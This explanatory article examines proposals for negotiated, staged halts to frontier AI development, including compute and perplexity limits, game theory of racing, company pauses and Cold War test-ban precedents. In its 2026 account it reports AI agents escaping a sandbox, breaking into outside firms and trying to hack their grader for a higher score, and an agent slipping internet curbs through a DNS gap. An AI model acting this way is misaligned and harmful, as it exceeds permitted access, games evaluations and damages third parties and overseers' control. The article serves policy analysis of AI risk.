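# Negotiated, staged halts to dangerous AI development

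## What a negotiated, staged halt is

A negotiated, staged halt to dangerous AI development is an agreement among AI developers or governments to stop a defined class of AI work together, in steps, on terms that each side can check, and with rules for starting again. Companies would usually stop training models more capable than any that exist, but keep selling, running and studying the models they already have. Researchers and campaigners have proposed versions of this since 2023. No such agreement was in force in early December 2026, although the heads of the leading American AI companies had been arguing in public for three months about how far to slow down.

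### What would stop

The proposals concern *frontier models*, general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build them. Each model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and training sets those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts the next fragment of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. This repeats across trillions of fragments. Pretraining is the slowest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Developers then train the network further on worked examples, human ratings and tasks with checkable answers, until it can hold a conversation or carry out a job on a computer.

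Nearly all of this comes down to multiplications and additions, which is why outsiders can count it. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic on two numbers, and the total for a model is its *training compute*. A common approximation for pretraining is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of text fragments, or tokens, in the training data. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter per token, and working out the corrections takes about four more. A model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The hardware gives a second route to the same total: 20,000 chips, each managing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, would reach it in about 65 days. An inspector who knows only the chips and the dates can thus test what a developer claims to have trained.

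Compute is an appealing thing to limit in large part because capability is much harder to measure. Big collections of chips need buildings and electricity, and the chips come from a very specific supply chain, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes about this in his own name, counts as a significant source of leverage. The leverage may not last, since frontier training may not always need many thousands of advanced chips, as Barnett and Scher (2025) caution in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

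*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems building more capable successors, which do the same in turn, with little or no human work. Partial versions already exist. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The figure is the company's own, and writing code is only part of building a model. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, advised the prime minister in November that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Recursive self-improvement would complicate a negotiated halt because negotiations are slow, and it would shorten the time between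 noticing a danger and having to act on it.

### Halt, pause, pacing and off-ramp

People use the following terms loosely, and much of the argument in late 2026 was between people who meant different things by them. A *halt* stops a defined class of AI development, such as training above a set limit, while other AI work continues. A *pause* is a halt that has an end date or that everybody expects to be short. *Pacing* means slowing the advance of AI capabilities without stopping it. An *off-ramp* is a negotiated way for a party to leave a dangerous course on terms it can accept.

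Suppose two invented companies, Alder and Birch, lead the field, and each is about to train a model with ten times the compute of its last. If both agree to train nothing larger than their present models for six months, then resume regardless of what they have learned, they have agreed to a pause. If both go ahead but start each new model only after outside testers have finished testing the previous one, so that a new generation arrives every fifteen months instead of every five, they are pacing. Under a halt, neither trains anything larger until they have met a condition, such as having a reliable test for whether a model is deceiving its testers, however long that takes.

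Suppose Alder has borrowed heavily to build data centres that only a bigger model would pay for, so stopping would bankrupt it. Birch might agree to rent part of those data centres to run its existing products. That would be Alder's off-ramp, and without it Alder would probably refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. If Alder stopped while Birch kept training, that would be *unilateral restraint*, which means slowing or stopping without any matching obligation on rivals.

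Barnett and Scher use the word more broadly. Their "Halt" is a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until the field is justifiably confident that it can continue without catastrophe, which they think might take decades of research. They distinguish this from an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let the world halt on demand. A government could build that infrastructure and never use it, and Carlsmith finds the case for having the option quite strong.

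Pacing and halting are less distinct than public statements suggest, because a company that could never meet the conditions for continuing would in effect have halted. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favours checkpoints. As NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes them, once a model reached a set level of capability, its developer would need evidence of particular safety properties before taking it further or releasing it.

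### The seven parts

Any agreement of this kind has to settle seven matters. The table continues the fictional example of Alder and Birch, and its terms are also invented.

| Part | What the parties must settle | Alder and Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Who stops, and whose absence would make stopping pointless | Both companies, plus any third company that comes within a year of them |
| Limit | Which work stops and which continues | No training above 10²⁶ FLOP; sales and safety research continue |
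| Trigger | The observable event or measurement that brings the obligation into force | Outside testers find that a model can do a month of AI research unaided |
| Steps | What happens first, and what follows | Day 1: no new large runs. Day 60: both register their chips. Day 180: the limit falls by half |
| Checks | How each party learns whether the other is complying (*verification*) | Inspectors compare chip logs with electricity use |
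| Response to a breach | What the others may do, and how quickly | Birch may resume 30 days after inspectors report a forbidden run |
| Exit | What loosens or ends the limit | The limit rises once the deception test has worked on three successive models |

The parts depend on one another. A limit is of little use if inspectors cannot observe violations, or if they have a right to respond within 30 days but a forbidden training run takes 20. The halt is staged because neither company wants to give up everything before it has seen the other give up something. The exit matters from the start, since a company that sees no way to resume training has less reason to sign.

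### The case for stopping and the case against

Most advocates of a halt worry first about loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Barnett and Scher regard this as the default outcome if anyone soon builds artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every activity of strategic importance. A second danger is misuse, in which terrorists or careless users use a capable model to make biological weapons or something comparably destructive. AI could also lead to conflict between states, because a government that sees a rival nearing a decisive lead may sabotage its data centres or go to war before the lead is complete. Barnett and Scher add the risk of a lasting authoritarian regime, which they rate as middling under a halt, while they rate the other three risks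 as low. Both are committed advocates. The British institute has less of a stake, and its letter is more cautious. It found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, but it was also highly uncertain that capabilities would outrun control.

The first objection to any halt is that the world would lose benefits from AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei hopes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and delay would harm people who are ill now. Some people doubt the danger. President Donald Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Others accept the danger but fear a rival more. Axios reported that American companies and policymakers worry that slowing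 alone would give the lead to China, whose openly downloadable models are closing the gap. Carlsmith supports preparing for restraint but thinks many international versions of it would concentrate power in whoever runs them. He also argues that people who grant that humanity survives some realistic cases only by holding AI back, but oppose every means of doing so, have no plan for those cases. Research is needed to estimate how likely those cases are, and whether rivals would stop too depends partly on negotiation.

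### From the 2023 letter to the proposals of 2026

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The letter specified the parties, a rough capability limit and a minimum length, but no way to check compliance and no response to a breach. The leading laboratories did not pause. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks, and nobody could say what the extra months were for.

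At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Samsung, promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. On paper, this was a conditional halt. Sloan (2024), in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, pointed out that the companies had not yet defined the thresholds, that the pledge had no legal force, and that it did not bind competitors who had not signed. The pledge was also unilateral, because each company's commitment to stop did not depend on what the others did.

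In 2025, the drafting moved to agreements between states. Barnett and Scher's May research agenda listed about 400 questions, many about how governments could monitor chips and enforce a halt. MIRI followed with a draft international agreement later that year.

Events in July 2026 changed the tone more than any draft did. OpenAI revealed on July 21 that its AI agents, programs that act on a computer without step-by-step instruction, had escaped a locked testing environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. They reached the open internet and broke into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Axios, the motive was a higher score on the evaluation. By Amodei's account, the agents acted as a swarm, attacked targets unrelated to their task, and tried to hack into the grader that evaluated their performance.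 Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei wrote that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. The incident is a public case of AI agents attacking outsiders they had not been told to attack, but it does not establish his forecast, which comes from the head of a competing company. That same month, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for an international framework able to slow development.

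In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He also ranked possible international agreements from easiest to hardest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*: a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, shared testing before release, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and a substantial cut in the overall rate of development or even a pause. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that pacing was needed and added that it did not mean stopping.

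On November 30 both companies went further, though neither proposed a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined principles for American legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and mentioned steps Anthropic had taken on its own. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and for proof of sufficient safeguards before developers pass each new capability threshold. Read strictly, the requirement for proof contains a conditional halt, but it lacks parties, an inspector and any consequence for going ahead without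 the proof.

### The position in early December 2026

No binding agreement to halt AI development exists between companies or between states. Six American companies signed the White House Accord on September 29. It covers internal controls and outside audits, and states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). On December 3, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported, officials and the signatories set target dates for the audits and controls, but none for a halt.

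Governments have gone no further than talks and one unwritten understanding. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in November, the US Treasury secretary said the two had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this, and the understanding concerns the use of AI in war and does not cover training.

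Britain wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester compact" on human control of AI at a summit in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The compact is still only a British proposal and does not aim to stop AI development, as Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports. But a White House official said in September that the US would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026).

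The closest text to a compulsory halt is a US congressional bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September. It would suspend development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and it would permanently ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders called for a pause again on the Senate floor on December 2 and intends to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. An act of Congress could bind every developer subject to American law, but it could not by itself force a Chinese company to stop.

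## How stopping alone differs from stopping by agreement

As long as no law covers every developer, a company considering stopping has to guess what its rivals will do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, shows why that guess matters so much and what an agreement could change.

### A payoff table for two developers

Alder and Birch, the two invented companies, can each either race, by training a larger model now, or stop. Suppose, for illustration, that the market for AI is worth 10 units. If both companies make the same choice, they get 5 each. If only one races, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Each company then subtracts the harm it expects to suffer from an AI catastrophe, which would hit both equally whoever caused it. This expected harm is h₁ if one company races, h₂ if both do, and zero if neither does.

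| What the companies do | Lower danger (h₁ = 2, h₂ = 3) | Higher danger (h₁ = 5, h₂ = 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | Alder 5, Birch 5 | Alder 5, Birch 5 |
| Alder races, Birch stops | Alder 7, Birch −1 | Alder 4, Birch −4 |
| Alder stops, Birch races | Alder −1, Birch 7 | Alder −4, Birch 4 |
| Both race | Alder 2, Birch 2 | Alder −2, Birch −2 |

When the danger is lower, the companies are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each does better by racing whatever the other does. If Birch stops, Alder gets 7 by racing and 5 by stopping. If Birch races, Alder gets 2 by racing and −1 by stopping. The same is true for Birch, so both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 5 each if both had stopped. A promise to stop doesn't change this if nothing enforces it, because each company still does better by breaking it.

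When the danger is higher, the two companies are in a *stag hunt*, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. Alder now does better by stopping if Birch stops (5 against 4), but it still does better by racing if Birch races (−2 against −4). Its best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks Birch is to stop. If that probability is q, stopping is worth 5q − 4(1 − q) = 9q − 4 to Alder and racing is worth 4q − 2(1 − q) = 6q − 2, so stopping is better only if q is above two-thirds. Two companies that both want to stop can end up racing because neither is confident enough that the other will stop.

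More generally, a company does best to stop if its rival stops and h₁ is greater than 4, or if its rival races and h₂ − h₁ is greater than 4. The second condition gives a company a self-interested reason to stop alone, but it is hard to meet because a second racer would have to add a lot of danger to what the first had already created. People who say that somebody else will build the technology anyway are in effect claiming that h₂ − h₁ is small. The table leaves out harm to everyone outside the two companies. A government that counted that harm would use much larger values of h, and could reasonably want both companies to stop even when neither wants to.

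An agreement can change the choice by penalizing cheating. Suppose that inspectors detect a forbidden training run with probability d, and that the company responsible then loses F. In the lower-danger case, racing while Birch stops is now worth 7 − dF, which is less than 5 once dF is above 2. With an even chance of detection and a penalty of 5, cheating yields 4.5, so Alder stops if Birch does. If Birch races, however, Alder gets −0.5 by racing and −1 by stopping, so it still races. The penalty has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Once dF is above 3, stopping is best whatever Birch does. That takes a penalty above 6 at even odds of detection, but 3.4 is enough if inspectors catch nine runs in ten, so better inspection can replace harsher punishment. In the higher-danger case, Alder will stop without a penalty if it has enough evidence to be more than two-thirds confident that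 Birch will stop.

A company that stops alone has no evidence that its rival has stopped too, and the rival faces no penalty for continuing. The company can start training again once it discovers that its rival never stopped, so its loss depends on how long the discovery takes and how far it falls behind in the meantime.

### What companies have done alone

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The company promised to pause training if its models outgrew its safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. The pause would have lasted until the safeguards caught up, and Anthropic itself would have judged when to begin and end it. A rewritten policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases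 AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Outsiders can hardly check whether Anthropic has such a lead, because that depends on what several companies have not yet released.

Anthropic's earlier promise took no account of what other developers did, and the change made it do so. The new promise still fell short of a *conditional commitment*, a promise to stop that takes effect only when named others are bound to stop too. According to Tech Trenches, a critic's blog, by June Anthropic had also made a pledge to slow down that applied only if every rival did the same. The blog said Anthropic would never have to keep it. OpenAI still had a promise that did not depend on its rivals. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company's Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development if a model reached a "Critical" level of risk.

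OpenAI paused part of its model development that summer. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, cited the July attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be Critical in cybersecurity. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, the later training on tasks with checkable answers, on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. Forlini described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety.

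The pause placed a real burden on OpenAI, which estimated that its new monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. But the company announced the two-week pause after it had begun, and no outside body confirmed what had stopped. Forlini noted that, without a full technical account of the July attack, it was difficult to say whether the new protections were adequate. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the field needed tools for coordinating such pacing across companies and countries.

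The second pause followed a smaller incident. On September 20, an agent in training was looking for information about the author of a blog post. It was supposed to have no access to the live internet, but it found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, the service that turns web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the agent first got the answer that Paris is the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions. OpenAI stopped that run permanently, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences again by attacking them.

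This incident also tested the safeguards OpenAI had announced in August, under which staff were expected to pause an activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. In September the automatic stop failed, staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped, and somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. If a company can be that slow to follow its own rule, its rivals have reason to want more than its promise to stop.

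OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after a pause of 11 days by the count in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had set teams of its own AI agents to try to escape from the training environment, and it repaired the previously unknown flaws they found. It announced the restart on October 23, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, so for three weeks a rival relying on its public statements could have believed that the pause was still on. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes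 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Neither pause obliged a rival to do anything. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days after the incident that led to the second pause. Tech Trenches reports that METR had researchers inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

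On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve its *alignment* (how well its behaviour fits human intentions). WPXI reported that no incident prompted the decision and that Amodei said he would extend the delay if safety had not progressed enough by January. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also added a short wait before it uses new models for capabilities research.

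Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or about a ninth of a twelve-month lead over a Chinese one. If METR is right about the speed-up, Anthropic also lost roughly as much progress in six weeks in late 2026 as it would have lost in twelve weeks a year earlier.

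But nobody outside Anthropic could confirm the pause. When StanislavKrym (2026) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and moved its chips to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another answered that announcing a fake pause so publicly would invite an employee to expose it. The blog Tech Trenches pointed out that no outsider had seen the original November date or would see the new start date. It also found that Anthropic's prospectus, filed on October 26 before the company sold shares to the public, said a new base model had been put off "for more than a month". False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even this critic believed that Anthropic had delayed something.

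Products kept coming out, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. OpenAI had resumed training frontier models on October 1. Investors did not punish Anthropic for waiting. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI, although the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy. The rise cannot show that restraint is profitable, but it weakens the assumption that a company always loses money by slowing down.

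### Why a company might stop anyway

Some people would stop because they do not want to take part in harm, whether or not others do. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September rather than contribute to what he saw as a race between his company and OpenAI to build systems that people may be unable to control. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted him as saying, "Neither company is acting responsibly". His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at above 10%, but he believed that Anthropic was trying its best. They disagree about what a person who accepts such a risk should do.

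A few advocates think a whole frontier company should do what Coxon did. It should close and say it did so because its product might end the human race and nobody knows how to make it safe. They doubt this alone would bring about a general halt, but they expect it to make governments take the danger seriously and to weaken AI companies' common excuse that others would carry on regardless. A company unwilling to close could spend its whole budget on safety research and coordination until the money ran out, and much of that research could use existing models. They also ask companies that would stop under some conditions to name those conditions. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find this out or why it would then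 act.

A closure would at least be easy to observe, since customers would lose the product and staff would leave. The company would also give up so much that people might believe its stated reason. A company can survive a six-week delay, so outsiders can suspect that the delay is a routine gap in the schedule. But if a company that was losing money closed, many people would conclude that its business had collapsed. Probably only OpenAI or Anthropic could convince people by closing, and either would lose any say over how the remaining companies build AI.

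Amodei's strategy is to set an example while continuing to develop AI, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He accepts that this works best for a leading company, and that leading also accelerates the field. thezvi replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race on capabilities as well as one on safety, and that this isn't worth it if its safety practices are still inadequate.

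The usual argument against stopping alone is still that rivals would carry on. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September. According to a proposal for a joint pause that Fudan University summarised, a laboratory that halted by itself would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims. Pachocki drew a different conclusion from the same competition, writing in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

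In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley put numbers on the argument for continuing. If AI has about an 80% chance of going well when a careful company builds it quickly, and about 60% when anyone else does, then stopping alone is a bad bet. But this comparison relies on two generous assumptions: that the careful company will certainly be first if it continues, and that its stopping won't change anyone else's behaviour.

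Let s be the chance that a lone stop leads to a general halt, and count a general halt as safe. The chance of a good outcome after stopping is then 0.6(1 − s) + s, or 0.6 + 0.4s. This exceeds the 0.8 chance from continuing only if s is above one-half, which is a lot to expect of one company. But if the careful company has only an even chance of being first, continuing gives 0.7, and s needs to exceed only one-quarter. Nobody has measured s. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay are weak evidence about it, since they were partial, short and hard to see. They do show that small acts of restraint did not by themselves bring about a general halt.

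### A first step meant to be matched

A party can also stop a little on its own, hoping that its rival will follow. During the Cold War, the American psychologist Charles Osgood developed a method for this called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT, which he described in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A state announces a series of small concessions in advance and explains that they are meant to reduce tension. It makes each concession on the promised date and chooses ones the other side can independently verify. It invites the other side to reciprocate but, at least for a time, continues even if it doesn't. Throughout, it keeps enough weapons to deter an attack. If the other side reciprocates, the state makes a larger concession next. If the other side takes advantage, the state limits its response to that move, then resumes the programme.

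Small steps limit how much one side loses if the other doesn't match them. In the lower-danger case above, Alder loses 3 units by stopping while Birch races, since it gets −1 instead of 2. If Alder gave up a tenth of the race at a time, and losses shrank in proportion, it would lose only 0.3 units on a step that Birch didn't match. Birch could still gain by cheating on any single step, but it would then lose the benefit of Alder's remaining steps. The method works more easily in a stag hunt, because each matched step gives Alder reason to raise its estimate of q.

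On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, just after completing a large series of tests. The United States and Britain kept testing. In August, after scientists from both sides had met in Geneva to discuss how to detect explosions, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union also refrained. The suspension would start on October 31, when treaty negotiations were due to open. Britain made a similar offer. All three states tested heavily that autumn before the suspension was due to start, and the Soviet Union exploded two more devices in early November. Eisenhower kept to the suspension anyway, and the testing stopped.

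The nuclear testing moratorium lasted almost 34 months without a treaty, inspections or agreed penalties. It rested on separate statements by each government that it would not test, and those commitments weakened over time. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet government said it would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had not promised to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and had tested four by the following spring. In Geneva, negotiators could not agree on how many inspections on Soviet soil a treaty would need, because small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes.

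On August 30, 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and did so two days later. It set off more than 50 explosions in about two months, including the largest ever, of about 50 megatons. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so preparations had begun while the moratorium was still in force. The United States responded with an underground test on September 15 but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. Its instruments could detect a large explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but they had not detected the Soviet preparations.

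A later attempt, in 1963, went better. In June President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. In August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, which they had been unable to agree how to check. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), treated that year's exchange of gestures as a partial trial of Osgood's approach. But the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had already frightened the American and Soviet governments into wanting an agreement, so it was not a clean trial.

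AI companies have matched one another's first steps at least once. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. thezvi welcomed both commitments but found that neither company was giving the full access it had promised, partly because each had trade secrets to protect. Anthropic's delay is further from Osgood's method, because the company publicised it after it had begun, gave rivals no way to check it, and addressed its call for matching limits mainly to legislators. On the same day, OpenAI invited every frontier developer to join it in declaring that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. The declaration had no numerical threshold or timetable, as Tech Trenches observed, so a rival could repeat it without stopping anything.

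## What is limited, and how the limit is measured

An agreement to halt AI development must define a limit before anyone can violate it. Some proposals would limit the computing used to build a model. Others would limit how well a model predicts text, how soon it may help build its successor, or how much danger its developer creates. In general, inspectors can learn less about danger from the quantities that are easier to count.

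The idea of a numerical limit predates the current debate. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever suggested limiting the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. They also wanted an international authority to inspect any project above some threshold of capability or computing. They gave no figure for the rate or the threshold.

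### Training compute

MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have states ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and developers could do smaller runs without approval.

The upper line is low by current standards. Training the model in the first section's example, with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, would take 45 times that much compute. A thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach the line in about 29 days. A developer has to choose the number of parameters and the amount of data before training starts, so an inspector can calculate the compute from the plan and refuse the run. Refusing it at that stage is a great advantage, because an untrained model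 cannot escape or be stolen.

Some models already in use are above the line. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Their ban covers new training, so people could keep using both. They set the line this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. They also expect algorithms and data to improve before any agreement takes effect, so a model trained at the line would be more capable than one trained with the same compute today.

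That improvement would continue after signing and gradually weaken the limit. Suppose, for illustration, that training efficiency triples every year. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then match one of 3 × 10²⁴ after a year and 9 × 10²⁴ after two, which is more than either of the models above used. After about three and a half years, a legal run would match the example model that was 45 times over the limit. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, this would take about 20 months. To hold capability steady at the slower rate, the parties would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year.

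AI may also speed up the erosion. A METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, said that gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Scher and colleagues try to address this by also restricting research into better algorithms, but inspectors can monitor chips much more easily than research. A limit on training also doesn't cover the computing a model uses when it answers, and a model that reasons for longer can solve harder problems without more training.

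A government could instead limit how companies divide their compute. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project about a week after the employees' petition of July 2026, suggests that companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Raising the customers' share to 100% would amount to a pause, although companies would still earn money from their existing models.

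Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the AI Futures Project would make companies publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share for capability research would pay for all of the work, and its rivals would get the benefits. Even so, the group assumes in its own model that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would.

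Companies could get around the rule by training on records of their customers' use, or by buying data that another company had generated with AI. The group would ban both, so auditors would need access inside the company. Because the limit is a fixed percentage, a company that doubles its chips also doubles its 5%. According to the group, most of the delay would come while models were still relatively weak, when extra time is least valuable.

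### Perplexity

Perplexity would catch many of the gains in efficiency that a compute limit misses, because it measures how well the trained model predicts text, whatever the training took. For each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. If the text has T tokens and the model gave probability pₜ to the token that actually came at position t, its log-perplexity is

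L = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

and its perplexity is e^L. Researchers also call L the cross-entropy loss. If a model always gives the right token a probability of one-half, L is 0.69 and perplexity is 2, as though the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens every time. Lower scores mean better predictions.

On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki published the scores of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The scores are from after pretraining and before any later training. The test text was a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table gives Pachocki's log-perplexity figures and converts them, assuming natural logarithms, into perplexity and the typical (geometric mean) probability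 of the right token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model he does not name | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
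| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Further capabilities that he cannot predict |

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The test would be a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He also wanted developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range before anyone uses one. He fears that AI could find a rush of improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring would not keep up.

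PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that he set no first limit or date. The proposal also does not specify exactly what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

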